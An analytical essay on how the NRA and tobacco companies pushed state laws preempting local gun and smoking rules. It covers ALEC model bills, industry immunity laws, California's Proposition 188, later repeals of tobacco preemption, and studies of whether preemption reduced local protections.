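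The NRA's timing was better than the tobacco companies'. When the Tobacco Institute made preemption its goal in 1989, hundreds of towns already had smoking ordinances, and antismoking groups had experienced local organisers who could defend them. The NRA began its preemption campaign when only a handful of towns had banned handguns, so its opponents had few local victories to protect and no large network of people who had worked on them.

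The NRA also joined state gun groups in suing cities that kept their ordinances, a method it still uses, according to The Trace. Broad state preemption laws left courts little room to side with the cities. In 1996 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down bans on certain assault weapons in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh because state law barred municipalities from regulating lawful gun ownership.

Illinois itself held out against preemption. *Historic Morton Grove, Illinois Handgun Ban May Be Overturned*, a warning from the Violence Policy Center, a gun control group, describes an NRA-backed bill that would have exempted only Chicago. The bill would have voided Morton Grove's ban and gun laws in more than 47 other communities, including rules on gun dealers and on firing guns within town limits.

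### How many states, and what "full" means

According to *The NRA's History of Success Continues*, in the NRA's magazine America's 1st Freedom, three states had some form of preemption before the 1980s and 41 did by 1991. *Firearm Preemption Laws* (Tartakovsky, 2013) surveys the statutes of every state.

| Date | States | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1980s | 3 | America's 1st Freedom | Some form of preemption |
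| 1981 | 7 | *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon* | Explicit limits or bars on local gun rules |
| 1991 | 41 | America's 1st Freedom | Some form of preemption |
| 2002 | 41 | Blocher | Preemption of some or all local gun control |
| 2009 | 43 | Pagán and colleagues | Ceilings on local firearm rules |
| 2013 | 45 | Tartakovsky | Preemption statutes of any strength |

The two starting figures probably differ because the larger one includes narrow laws. The count was 41 in both 1991 and 2002, yet the 2002 fact sheet lists Georgia, Utah and Wyoming as having enacted preemption within the previous few years. Either those states had replaced weaker laws or the two counts used different definitions. By any of these figures, the number of states with preemption grew at least fivefold between the Morton Grove ban and 2002, and most of the growth seems to have come in the first ten years.

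A total of 41 or 45 makes the laws look more alike than they were. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon* sorts the statutes into three grades:

- Specific preemption bars local rules on named subjects and leaves the rest to cities. California, for example, reserves gun registration and the licensing of handguns kept on private property.
- Partial preemption bars local gun rules in general and then lists exceptions, as in Wisconsin and Texas.
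- Absolute preemption bars all of them. In Pennsylvania no county or town may "in any manner regulate" the lawful ownership, possession, transfer or transport of guns.

"Full preemption" normally means the last of these, but writers disagree about how to classify a law with a few exceptions. David Kopel, a scholar who supports gun rights, concluded in 2003 that only about half of the states with preemption laws banned all local gun laws. Tartakovsky put only four states in his lowest category, limited scope: Alabama, California, Colorado and Illinois. The Trace says that 43 states "broadly" preempt local gun laws. These statements are compatible if a state with a general ban and a few exceptions counts as having broad but not total preemption. The 2002 fact sheet left out a state-by-state chart because a simple yes or no might discourage health advocates in states where cities could still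 do a lot.

### What the NRA had that cigarette makers lacked

Philip Morris had to create the National Smokers Alliance, while the NRA already had millions of voluntary members, many of whom followed gun legislation closely. *America's 1st Freedom* credits these members with the NRA's lobbying success. The NRA has an obvious interest in saying so, but legislators' behaviour is consistent with the claim. A state legislator who voted against the NRA could expect letters from constituents, whereas one who voted against a tobacco company might well gain votes.

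The NRA also benefited from where its members lived. In a 2011 Gallup poll cited by Blocher, 43.6 percent of rural residents personally owned a gun, compared with 15.6 percent in large cities. Rural legislators could vote for preemption knowing that their own towns were unlikely to want stricter rules. This suggests that the NRA might have done fairly well even with a weaker organisation, although it doesn't explain why so many legislatures acted within the same ten years.

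Gun owners could also claim a constitutional right, while tobacco companies had no constitutional text to cite for the "smokers' rights" they tried to write into their bills. The gun owners' claim failed in the Morton Grove cases, but legislators could still act on it, and voters who believed in an individual right to own a gun wanted protection regardless of the Seventh Circuit's ruling. The Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a handgun for self-defence in 2008 and applied it to cities in 2010. By then, legislatures had already given gun owners much wider protection from local laws. Blocher calls this protection a "statutory Second Amendment". The Regulatory Review's *Arguments Against a "Statutory Second Amendment"* (2022) summarises his view that preemption laws have stopped more local gun rules than the Supreme Court has in over 200 years.

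All this let the NRA campaign under its own name, whereas the cigarette makers usually hid their sponsorship. The NRA published its priorities and told members which legislators had helped. Secrecy had made the tobacco companies vulnerable because opponents could use a leaked memo as an argument against the bill. The NRA's open support for preemption gave opponents no such scandal to expose, so they had to argue about the policy.

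### Model bills and how researchers trace them

The NRA had its own model preemption law and worked with the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and private members such as companies and trade groups. ALEC's members meet in task forces organized by policy area, where a legislator or private member brings a draft. For most of ALEC's history, the two groups voted separately and both had to approve the draft. ALEC's board, which consists of legislators, then reviewed the text. Legislators could fill in their state's name on an approved model and introduce it as their own bill, and they were not required to tell colleagues where it came from.

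ALEC's model firearms bill is the Consistency in Firearms Regulation Act. Truthout's *Machine Guns on the Vegas Strip* dates it to 1995 or earlier. The bill bars cities and counties from regulating guns differently from the state and from suing the makers of guns or ammunition. The ban on lawsuits became important once cities began to file them.

Truthout printed passages from a Nevada bill, AB 340, beside matching passages from the ALEC model bill. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon* reports that legislators in nine states introduced bills mirroring the model in the 2011–12 sessions alone.

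Software lets researchers compare many more bills. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez matched the text of ALEC's model bills against state bills and found that legislators with less staff, time and experience were more likely to rely on the models. In 2019 "Copy, Paste, Legislate", an investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, used a computer program to compare nearly a million state bills with known model bills from all kinds of interest groups. It found that legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills almost entirely from models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of those bills became law.

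Maine's and Wisconsin's gun preemption statutes each list the subjects that cities may not regulate. Both lists start with "sale, purchase, purchase delay, transfer, ownership, use" and continue to taxation, and Wisconsin's has all thirteen of Maine's items in the same order, plus one more. Two drafters are unlikely to have arrived at "purchase delay" independently. But the match alone doesn't show whether Wisconsin's drafters worked from Maine's statute, an NRA draft or some earlier text that both states used. Nor does it show whether Wisconsin would have passed a preemption law without a model to copy, since a legislature with the votes and a competent drafter could have written one quickly. Text matching also misses laws whose drafters took the idea but rewrote the words.

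The dates also weigh against giving ALEC too much credit. If 41 states already had some preemption by 1991, a model bill that researchers can trace back only to 1995 can't be shown to have produced those laws. ALEC may have had an earlier version, and it had been bringing legislators and lobbyists together for years. But on the available evidence, the NRA's own campaign better explains the first wave, and ALEC's model bill seems to have mattered more for later bills that strengthened existing laws.

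### The gun owners' case for one law in each state

Around 1970 the federal government published a compendium of state and local gun laws. America's 1st Freedom's *Lessons In The Value Of Strong State Firearms Preemption Laws* (2020) describes these laws as an incomprehensible patchwork of city and county rules that law-abiding owners could not confidently follow. *Preemption Protects Gun Owners* (2018), from the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, makes the same point with the example of a trip to the grocery store that passes through three or four sets of rules. The worry is serious because breaking a gun law can be a crime, so a driver with a legally owned pistol in the car could commit an offence by crossing an unmarked town line.

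The NRA also argues that a city should not be able to take away a right people have in the rest of the state. Its main example is New York City, which required special permits to own or carry a handgun and where prosecutors charged police officers with corruption in the licensing system. Blocher, who opposes broad preemption, concedes that local control has been abused, since southern authorities once used gun laws to disarm Black Americans. But he argues that states and courts can correct an abusive city without forbidding all local rules.

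The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, warns that Washington State has nearly 2,000 local governments, each of which could add its own gun rules if the state repealed preemption. That census figure overstates the problem because it includes school, fire and water districts, which do not write gun laws. Washington has a few hundred cities, towns and counties, which is still a lot for a traveller to keep track of.

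Blocher's main answer is that people already cope with local variation in speed limits, traffic rules and alcohol sales. This seems right for many gun laws, but not all. As with cigarette labels and smoking sections, uniformity matters most where the regulated thing moves. Gun owners who travel can face different rules on carrying and transport in each town, and a single state rule would spare them real legal risk. Rules on where dealers may open shops or where people may fire guns affect people already in the town, who can find out what the rules are. Most states nevertheless barred local rules of both kinds, though a law limited to carrying and transport would have met the traveller's complaint.

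Blocher also argues that the original reason for preemption is gone, because the Supreme Court's decisions of 2008 and 2010 bar cities from banning handguns. O'Shea's *Why Firearm Federalism Beats Firearm Localism* defends leaving gun policy to the states. O'Shea contends that neither judicial tradition nor the priorities of today's urban gun owners support deferring to cities. A city's gun owners are a minority there but may have allies in the rest of the state, so moving the decision to the state protects them. It also takes the decision away from the city's majority, which has to live with most of the shootings. Weighing those two interests is a political question that better data on compliance costs would not settle.

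### City lawsuits and the Smith & Wesson boycott

Preemption stopped city councils from passing gun ordinances, but cities could still sue the gun industry. In October 1998 New Orleans sued gun makers over guns that it said lacked adequate safety features. Chicago followed in November, accusing makers and dealers of creating a public nuisance by supplying suburban shops that they knew served city criminals. More than thirty cities and counties eventually sued, hoping to recover what shootings cost them in policing and hospital care, much as the states were then recovering from tobacco companies the cost of treating smokers.

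The suits also gave cities a way to get new rules without going through a legislature. A manufacturer facing dozens of expensive cases might agree to change how it designed and sold guns. In March 2000 the American handgun maker Smith & Wesson did so in an agreement with the Clinton administration and several local governments. It promised to supply locks, to work on guns that only their owners could fire, and to hold its dealers to a code of conduct. In return, the governments would drop their suits or not file them.

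The NRA denounced the agreement, and many gun owners and dealers stopped buying from Smith & Wesson. Its British owner, Tomkins, had bought the company for about $112 million in 1987 and sold it in 2001 for about $15 million and the buyer's assumption of some debts. The boycott was probably not the only cause of the lower price, because demand for handguns was already weak and lawsuits threatened every manufacturer. But no other major gun maker signed a similar agreement.

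The boycott suggests that the gun lobby was more than an industry acting through a membership group. Tobacco companies recruited smokers and directed what they did, whereas gun owners punished a manufacturer for compromising, and the rest of the industry noticed. The NRA's interests overlapped heavily with those of gun makers, but its members could push both toward a harder line than the companies might have chosen on financial grounds alone.

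### State laws against city suits

Gun groups also sought protection from lawsuits in state legislatures. Atlanta sued gun makers in February 1999, and within days Georgia enacted a law that reserved to the state the right to bring such suits. This preempted cities' power to sue, much like the clause in ALEC's model. Louisiana passed a law the same year that applied retroactively to New Orleans's pending case, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2001. By 2005, about thirty states had some law limiting suits against the gun industry.

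Courts were sceptical of many suits even without such laws. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's case in 2004. Others survived, including one by Gary, Indiana, which the Indiana Supreme Court allowed to proceed in 2003. No city had won a judgment at trial, so the industry complained less about verdicts than about the cost of defending the cases and the possibility of more settlements like Smith & Wesson's. Manufacturers sold guns in every state, so state laws could not remove that threat as long as a few states allowed suits.

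### The immunity act of 2005

The NRA had promoted state authority over cities, but it now sought and won an act of Congress limiting which lawsuits every state's courts could hear.

The first serious attempt to pass an immunity bill failed in the Senate on March 2, 2004. Gun control supporters had won a 52–47 vote to attach a renewal of the federal ban on assault weapons, and the NRA then urged senators to defeat the whole bill, which they did, 90–8. *Victory in the Senate* (2005), by the NRA's political action committee, NRA-PVF, attributed the later success to "elections". It said that the 2004 elections had added four pro-gun votes and helped remove the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle. The NRA was praising its own work, but the vote counts support its explanation. The immunity bill already had broad backing in 2004, and its sponsors lacked only the votes to keep out amendments. Four votes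 would have been enough to reverse the 52–47 result.

The new bill, S. 397, had 62 co-sponsors from both parties. Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey proposed exempting suits over injuries to children, but the Senate rejected his amendment 35–64, according to NRA-ILA's *Roll Call Vote On The Lautenberg Amendment to S. 397* (2005). The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 109th Congress* (2005) shows that the bill passed 65–31 on July 29. The House passed it unchanged on October 20, by 283–144, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 109th Congress > House > Vote 533* (2005). President George W. Bush signed it on October 26.

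The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars governments and injured people from suing makers and sellers of guns, ammunition or components, or their trade associations, in state or federal court for harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of the product. The act applies to actions "brought or continued", according to its official title in the Congressional Record's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005), so judges also had to dismiss cases already under way.

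The text lists six kinds of case that may still go ahead:

- a suit by a victim against someone convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug crime;
- a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to a person the seller should know is likely to misuse it, or for negligence based on breaking a safety law;
- a suit against a maker or seller that knowingly broke a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one;
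- a suit for breach of contract or warranty;
- a suit over injuries from a defect in design or manufacture, unless someone fired the gun deliberately in committing a crime, in which case the shooter's act counts as the only cause;
- enforcement of federal gun laws by the U.S. Attorney General.

Supporters said the act protected honest businesses. In NRA-ILA's *Historic Victory for NRA* (2005), Wayne LaPierre, the organisation's executive vice president, said that no other industry had to defend itself when a violent criminal it had never met misused its product. NRA-ILA's *U.S. House Passes S. 397* (2005) assured members that people could still sue a company that broke the law or made a defective gun. The argument is fair in principle, since a manufacturer usually has no control over a stranger's decision to shoot somebody, and the cost of winning case after case can ruin a small firm.

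But that principle does not address the cities' main allegation, that some makers kept supplying dealers they had reason to suspect of selling to traffickers. Such a case concerns the company's own choice of dealers. Under the act, a plaintiff normally has to show that the company knowingly broke a specific statute, and careless distribution is not enough. Judges often have to decide whether a claim meets this standard before the plaintiff can demand the company's sales records.

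The protection is much wider than the one cigarette makers got from Congress. After *Cipollone*, smokers could still sue over false statements and conspiracy. The gun industry's statute bars most claims over criminal shootings under any legal theory, with the listed exceptions. The exception for violations of statutes matters most for later events because state legislatures can pass new statutes on how companies sell and market guns. Several have since done so to allow lawsuits again.

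## How tobacco preemption was halted and partly repealed, 1994–2026

Tobacco preemption laws, like gun preemption laws, spread quickly at first. Health groups slowed them in the mid-1990s, and some legislatures later repealed them, while few states have repealed a gun preemption law. The tobacco industry's worst defeat came in California in 1994, when voters rejected a Philip Morris measure that would have overridden every local tobacco law in the state.

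### Two rival bills in Sacramento

By 1993 local ordinances guaranteed nearly two-thirds of California's workers a smoke-free workplace, and in 1994 cities and counties were passing one or two more ordinances each week. Glantz and Balbach attribute much of this pace to Proposition 99, a 1988 ballot measure that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and set aside a fifth of the money for anti-smoking education.

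The California legislature considered two competing bills in 1993. AB 13, by Assembly Member Terry Friedman, made nearly all workplaces smoke-free and preempted local rules for the same workplaces. The California Restaurant Association had insisted on the preemption clause as a condition of its support. AB 996, the tobacco industry's bill, allowed smoking at work wherever the ventilation met a standard that most building codes already contained, and it preempted all future local tobacco laws. AB 996 passed the Assembly 42–34 and died in a Senate committee.

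AB 13 divided the health groups. In 1989 the national cancer, heart and lung associations had advised their affiliates that it was "better to have no law than one that eliminates" local authority. The California affiliates supported AB 13 anyway, because no city could go further than a complete ban. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights replied that the industry could later weaken the ban and keep the preemption. Friedman added a clause returning power to the cities if that happened, but the legislature's lawyers advised him that one legislature cannot bind the next.

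In March 1994 a Senate committee amended the bill to allow smoking areas in restaurants and bar all future local ordinances, roughly as the critics had predicted. The affiliates withdrew their support, newspapers attacked the committee, and the next committee removed both amendments. Governor Pete Wilson signed the bill in July.

The final text of AB 13 preempted local smoking rules only where the state ban applied, so cities could still restrict smoking in exempted places such as hotel lobbies. When San Jose required a smoke-free television room in a nursing home, the state health department sued the city, and in 1998 an appeals court ruled for San Jose.

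### Proposition 188 as a health measure

Philip Morris had started planning in November 1993 to take AB 996 to the voters. According to *Undermining Popular Government* (Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues, 1995), the law firm Nielsen, Merksamer drafted the initiative and the Dolphin Group, a public relations firm, ran the campaign. Restaurant owners filed it in January 1994. It would have voided about 300 local laws, including 85 requiring smoke-free workplaces and 96 requiring smoke-free restaurants. Once AB 13 and a new state law on sales to minors had passed, it would have replaced those too.

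The replacement was much weaker. The official summary, *Smoking and Tobacco Products. Local Preemption. Statewide Regulation. Initiative Statute* (1994), describes a ban on public smoking "with significant exceptions". The measure let restaurants keep smoking sections and left bars unregulated. The sentence that overrode local laws was the last line of page nine.

R.J. Reynolds had doubts about the plan. Tim Hyde, one of its executives, warned in January that a defeat would put California's voters on record and make it harder for officials everywhere to resist smoking bans. He wrote that even a victory would leave the Proposition 99 money with the industry's opponents. He also objected that five million dollars was a lot of money, and the companies ended up spending nearly four times as much.

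The campaign used a front group called Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Its callers asked voters whether they would support a uniform state law restricting smoking, and it mailed a petition to those who said yes. A leaflet sent with the petition promised to replace a "crazy patchwork quilt" of ordinances with one tough law. The group's mail to smokers instead described the measure as a chance to protect their right to smoke. The group needed 385,000 signatures and turned in 607,000. The acting secretary of state suspected fraud, but a court refused to let him survey a sample of the signers.

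In mid-July the measure led 52 percent to 38 in an independent poll. The campaign planned to stay out of sight, sending 15 million pieces of mail and running no television ads. The front group had an unlisted telephone number. The League of Women Voters cancelled a broadcast debate after the group declined to send anyone.

### How voters learned who was paying

The measure's opponents influenced its official title and summary before it qualified for the ballot. Carolyn Martin and Tony Najera of the American Lung Association had worked on Proposition 99 and knew that many voters read only those parts. Their coalition hired a lawyer to put its case to the attorney general, whose final wording emphasized the repeal of local laws. The front group sued over the voter pamphlet and lost in August.

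By mid-September the polls were even, but the coalition had almost no money for advertising. The California Wellness Foundation, a health charity, then paid $4 million for a neutral information campaign. Its advertisements showed the ballot arguments and the largest donors on each side, and gave a free number to call for the official pamphlet. Five cigarette companies were the largest donors in favour, and the donors against included the cancer, lung and heart associations. Aguinaga and colleagues date the campaign to September, while Glantz and Balbach give October 17. The later date seems right, because an American Tobacco analysis sent on October 21 still discussed what the foundation "may spend". The same analysis concluded that an effective $3 million advertising campaign about the sponsors would almost certainly defeat the measure.

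Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights found another way to name the sponsors. It complained to the Federal Communications Commission that stations had to broadcast the front group's full legal name, which included the words "Philip Morris, Inc. and other tobacco companies". Many stations changed the advertisements at once. In the last week, the national cancer and heart associations paid to air commercials with C. Everett Koop, a former Surgeon General. They had previously left such contests to their state affiliates.

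On November 8, 70.7 percent of voters rejected Proposition 188, which lost in every county. Aguinaga and colleagues report that the industry spent $18,944,675 and the coalition raised $1,333,543, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The ratio falls to about 3.5 to 1 if the coalition's total is combined with the foundation's $4 million, which was formally neutral but did the measure great harm.

The companies' own tracking polls showed that people turned against the measure as they learned who sponsored it, but disclosure was probably only part of the reason. When the campaign began, voters in towns without smoking rules had some reason to think the initiative would give them stronger protections. After AB 13 became law in July, a Yes vote meant weaker rules nearly everywhere, and Reynolds's analysts expected supporters of smoking limits to switch sides. Voters also learned from the publicity that the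 measure would weaken the strong laws they already had. Of those who voted No, 38 percent said they wanted to protect smoke-free places, and 22 percent cited the tobacco sponsorship.

Proposition 188 was nearly identical to AB 996, so the public's vote can be compared with the Assembly's. Of the 42 Assembly members who had voted for AB 996, 41 represented districts that rejected the initiative. Those 41 had received an average of $29,588 from the tobacco industry, against $6,609 for members whose votes matched their districts'. The comparison is imperfect because the public voted seventeen months later, after AB 13 and a loud campaign, but it seems unlikely that so many districts had wanted the bill in 1993.

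### The strike force and the rule against trading

In 1996 national health organisations formed a strike force on preemption to help state coalitions recognise and oppose the bills. Crosbie and Schmidt report that health groups in these years ran press campaigns about preemption itself, briefed legislators, collaborated nationally and worked more closely with lawyers. The effort followed the 1989 advice to give up a bill rather than accept preemption in it. This advice helped against late amendments, because a coalition that had already decided to kill its own bill if preemption was added was much harder to pressure into accepting it.

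The argument against the rule is that it can leave people unprotected. AB 13 broke the rule, but it brought smoke-free workplaces to towns that might have waited many years for an ordinance. Glantz had opposed the statewide ban on smoking in bars because he doubted that the legislature would pass a strong law. On January 1, 1998, the day the ban took effect, he walked into a bar in Stinson Beach and found the air clear. But the affiliates got a good result partly because someone else was holding to the rule, and because they withdrew their support when the Senate committee widened the preemption.

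The spread of preemption slowed after 1996. Corporate Accountability's *Big Tobacco set public health back decades by pitting states against cities*, a campaign group's summary of Crosbie and Schmidt's research, counts seven state laws preempting local smoke-free rules between 1986 and 1991, ten more in the next five years, and only seven between 1997 and 2008. Corporate Accountability credits health groups for the slowdown, although the industry may also have run out of friendly legislatures. Nearly all the 1996 preemption bills that Siegel and colleagues counted failed, which is better evidence that resistance mattered because the industry's allies were clearly still trying that year.

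### Suing the cities

Where state law had no express preemption clause, the industry could still ask a court to find implied preemption. *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances* (Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz, 2004) examined 28 communities that were sued or threatened with suits between 1987 and 2003. Courts upheld 14 ordinances and overturned nine. Four communities amended or rescinded theirs to avoid a suit, and one case was pending. The challengers lost or dropped 16 of 27 implied preemption claims, and they never won by arguing that an ordinance denied businesses equal protection of the law.

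The paper concludes that the industry usually loses and that cities should defend their ordinances. That is fair as legal advice, but the record looks better from the industry's side, because 13 of the 27 resolved disputes ended with an ordinance struck down, weakened or withdrawn. The paper also covers cases chosen to illustrate common legal strategies, so its percentages do not describe all such suits.

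A weak legal claim could still defeat a local ordinance. In 1994 Puyallup, Washington, passed the state's first smoke-free restaurant ordinance, and nine restaurant owners sued with money from R.J. Reynolds. The city attorney had found nothing in state law against the ordinance, but the council feared years of appeals and repealed it within months. The council also agreed to pay the other side's legal fees if a court ever found that a later ordinance violated the state smoking law. No health group had offered help. Marquette, Michigan, spent only $80,000 to take its case to the state supreme court, although it lost the part about restaurants.

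East Brunswick, New Jersey, had more support when vending machine companies challenged its ban on cigarette machines. The town attorney's private firm worked at a discount, and health groups filed briefs. The town lost at trial but won in the state supreme court in 1994. Nixon and colleagues suggest that outside legal help often determined whether a town kept fighting. That is plausible, since Puyallup gave up without testing its case.

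### The settlement that needed Congress

By 1997 about forty states were suing the cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. That June the companies and a group of state attorneys general announced a proposed national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and limit their advertising. In return, the settlement would end the states' suits, ban class actions and punitive damages for past conduct, and cap what the companies paid to individual plaintiffs each year.

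The attorneys general could settle their own cases, but they could not waive private citizens' right to sue. Only Congress could do that, and doing so would have given the tobacco companies a form of liability immunity, like the protection gun makers won in 2005. The health groups split again. Some thought FDA regulation and higher prices would save enough lives to justify the limits on lawsuits. Others, including Koop, thought only the threat of lawsuits had ever made the companies bargain.

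Senator John McCain of Arizona turned the proposal into a bill. His committee approved it 19–1 in April 1998, with a larger payment of $516 billion, a higher cigarette price and a looser cap on damages. The companies withdrew their support within days and spent about $40 million on advertisements calling the bill a tax increase. In May the Senate removed the cap, so the companies no longer had anything to gain. On June 17 the Senate voted 57–42 to end debate, three votes short of the sixty needed, and the bill died.

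*The Continuing Tobacco War*, a 2000 law journal article, describes the smaller deal that followed, the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998. The companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion and to close the Tobacco Institute, their trade association. The agreement did not need Congress's approval and left individual smokers free to sue.

Opponents of immunity got what they wanted, but their success left cigarettes outside FDA regulation until 2009. The FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it the authority.

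### What the 2009 act took from the states and what it left

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power over tobacco products. Philip Morris supported the act, but its main rivals did not. The table shows how the act divides authority. The first four provisions in the table are in Section 916.

| Provision | Effect on state and local power |
|---|---|
| Preservation clause | States, cities and tribes may adopt measures stricter than the act's, including bans on sale |
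| Preemption clause | Only federal rules apply to product standards, review before sale, adulteration, misbranding, labelling, registration, good manufacturing standards and "modified risk" products |
| Savings clause | The preemption clause does not reach rules on sale, distribution, possession, exposure, access, advertising and promotion, or use, nor on fire safety or reporting information to the state |
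| Liability clause | The act does not change state product liability law |
| Amendment to the cigarette labelling act | States and cities may restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content |

The last provision returned some of the power that Congress had taken away in 1969. A city could now limit where cigarette advertisements appear, though it still could not require its own health warning in them.

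Local bans on flavoured tobacco raised the question of whether a sales rule can count as a product standard. The act banned flavours in cigarettes except menthol. Cities went further and stopped shops from selling other flavoured products and, later, menthol cigarettes. The companies argued that a ban on selling a flavour works as a product standard because it forces them to change what they make. They also argued that Congress exempted menthol because it meant menthol cigarettes to stay on the market.

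The first argument has some merit, since flavour is a property of the product. A federal judge in Minnesota accepted it in a case about Edina's ordinance, but upheld the ordinance because the savings clause protects sales rules even if they are also product standards. Twinamatsiko (2022), in *Tobacco Industry Tries, but Fails, to Argue Federal Preemption*, found that every court to consider the question had sided with the local government. The Second Circuit upheld New York City's partial restriction in 2013, and the Ninth Circuit upheld Los Angeles County's complete ban in 2022. The Ninth Circuit held that leaving menthol legal is different from requiring that shops be able to sell it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Los Angeles case in 2023.

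Edina might well have lost without the savings clause. *Tobacco policy coverage in California jurisdictions*, a 2025 paper, reports that nearly 400 local governments had adopted flavour rules, but about 80 percent of them were in California or Massachusetts. The federal act leaves cities free to regulate sales only as far as their own state allows.

### Repeal, state by state

Maine repealed its tobacco preemption law in 1997. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal a ban on stricter local smoking rules. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, by Mowery and colleagues (2012), lists eight states that followed: Illinois, Louisiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, Oregon, Iowa and, for some settings only, North Carolina. Courts in Kentucky and South Carolina decided that statutes long thought to preempt local smoking laws did not. Some legislatures repealed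 preemption on its own, and others repealed it while adopting a statewide smoke-free law, which left less for cities to add.

Colorado's form of preemption was to withhold a city's share of state cigarette tax revenue if the city taxed or licensed cigarette sales. Health advocates persuaded the legislature to end this penalty in 2019. By 2022, Colorado voters had approved at least nine local tobacco tax increases, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. Tennessee loosened its preemption of local smoking rules in 2022 by letting cities and counties ban smoking in bars and music venues that admit only adults over 21.

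Crosbie and Schmidt found in 2020 that ten of the 25 state laws preempting smoke-free rules had been fully repealed, after an average of 11 years. That average probably understates how long such laws last, because it leaves out the 15 that had not been fully repealed. Florida's 1985 law was still in force in 2021.

Repeal also seems to have stalled. Mowery and colleagues counted 18 states that preempted local smoking rules in a major setting at the end of 2001 and 12 at the end of 2011. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation reported 13 in 2022. The two sources may define preemption slightly differently, but their counts show no further decline. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*, a 2020 study of Tennessee counties, reports that the number of states with tobacco preemption of any kind fell from more than 31 at the peak in the 1990s to 23 in March 2018.

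### Age-21 laws and new ceilings

In the 2010s health groups campaigned to raise the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. Cities went first, then states, and Congress raised the federal age in December 2019. Each state bill gave the industry a chance to seek preemption, much as the Synar amendment of 1992 had. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, supported state age-21 bills that expanded preemption, according to *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* (Dobbs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2023).

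Dobbs and colleagues read the sales-age laws of all fifty states as of October 2022. Twenty-six expressly stopped cities from setting stricter rules, up from 19 in a 2014 count. Seven states had introduced or widened preemption while raising the age: Arkansas, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Massachusetts, Texas and Utah. No state had removed it. Texas went furthest, replacing a clause that had protected local authority with preemption. Another 18 states had no provision on the subject, but they judged from past court decisions that local rules in eight of those states might be preempted anyway.

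Some of these laws offered very little in exchange for preemption. When Florida raised its tobacco sales age to 21 in 2021, federal law already banned sales to anyone younger. The new part of the law ended local power over the sale and marketing of tobacco, including menthol cigarettes. Massachusetts was less severe, letting towns raise the age themselves until a deadline, and 230 of its 351 municipalities had done so. The town of Brookline later got around the state's cap on local age limits by banning sales to anyone born since the start of 2000, whatever their age, and the state's highest court upheld the ban in 2024.

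Columbus, Ohio, voted in December 2022 to end sales of flavoured tobacco, and the same month the state legislature passed a bill to stop cities from regulating tobacco. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, vetoed it. The legislature then put the same language into the 2023 budget. DeWine vetoed that too, but lawmakers completed an override in January 2024. Columbus and more than a dozen other cities sued under the state constitution's home-rule provision, which Cleveland had relied on in its trans-fat case. A county judge ruled for the cities in 2024, and the state appealed.

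### Did preemption change what happened in towns?

Health groups have long assumed that preemption reduces local protection. The evidence mostly supports this, but it is too limited to justify their certainty.

Mowery and colleagues compared the 18 states that preempted local smoking rules at the end of 2001 with the other 32 and the District of Columbia. The preemption states averaged 34.8 local ordinances and the others 80.8. The difference was not statistically significant because the numbers varied widely within each group. California alone had 706 ordinances. Excluding it lowers the second group's average to about 61, and excluding Massachusetts as well lowers it to about 48. Typical states in the two groups may have differed very little, since six of the 18 preemption states and ten of the other 33 jurisdictions had fewer than ten ordinances.

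The researchers also found, using a national survey, that a higher share of people worked in completely smoke-free workplaces in states that allowed local rules, after adjustment for tobacco taxes, the strength of state smoking law, region and personal characteristics. If preemption had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 6 percent of the time (P = 0.06), which is just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Smokers in preemption states were also less likely to support smoke-free places, and that result was statistically significant. This may be because they had never lived through a local debate or got used to a local ban.

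This evidence all comes from a single point in time. A state whose voters care little about smoking may be more likely to accept preemption and to have few ordinances, which would exaggerate preemption's effect. The opposite bias is also possible, because the industry often pushed for preemption just after the first towns in a state had acted.

A study in Oregon came closer to measuring harm to health. The state had barred new local smoking rules but let existing ones stand. Stark and colleagues, whose work Mowery and colleagues describe, tested nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers for a carcinogen specific to tobacco and found higher levels in towns that could no longer pass a ban. This is good evidence that local bans protected workers. Blaming preemption for the difference also requires assuming that some towns without bans would have passed them if the state had let them, which is likely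 but unproven.

Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, followed states from 1999 to 2021. Preemption of workplace smoking rules was associated with about 0.37 fewer localities acting in a state each year (P = 0.002), although the result for the share of localities fell just short of significance. Illinois had two local workplace laws during preemption and 27 after repeal. Louisiana went from none to 21, and Mississippi, which had preempted only rules for government buildings, went from 13 to 55. Nevada and Rhode Island had none before or after repeal. Repeal often coincided with a national wave of smoke-free laws, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

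Chakraborty and colleagues also found that cities kept passing the tobacco laws that preemption still allowed. Some banned smoking in parks or at transit stops, and others added penalties for selling to minors. In Michigan, where preemption covered restaurants and bars, 20 localities passed rules for other workplaces. California's cities and counties closed an average of six of the 16 loopholes that researchers had identified in AB 13.

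Studies also classify California inconsistently, which is a weakness in the whole literature. Chakraborty and colleagues count it as a preemption state for the entire period because of AB 13. Mowery and colleagues count it as a state without preemption, and it supplies more than a quarter of the ordinances in that group.

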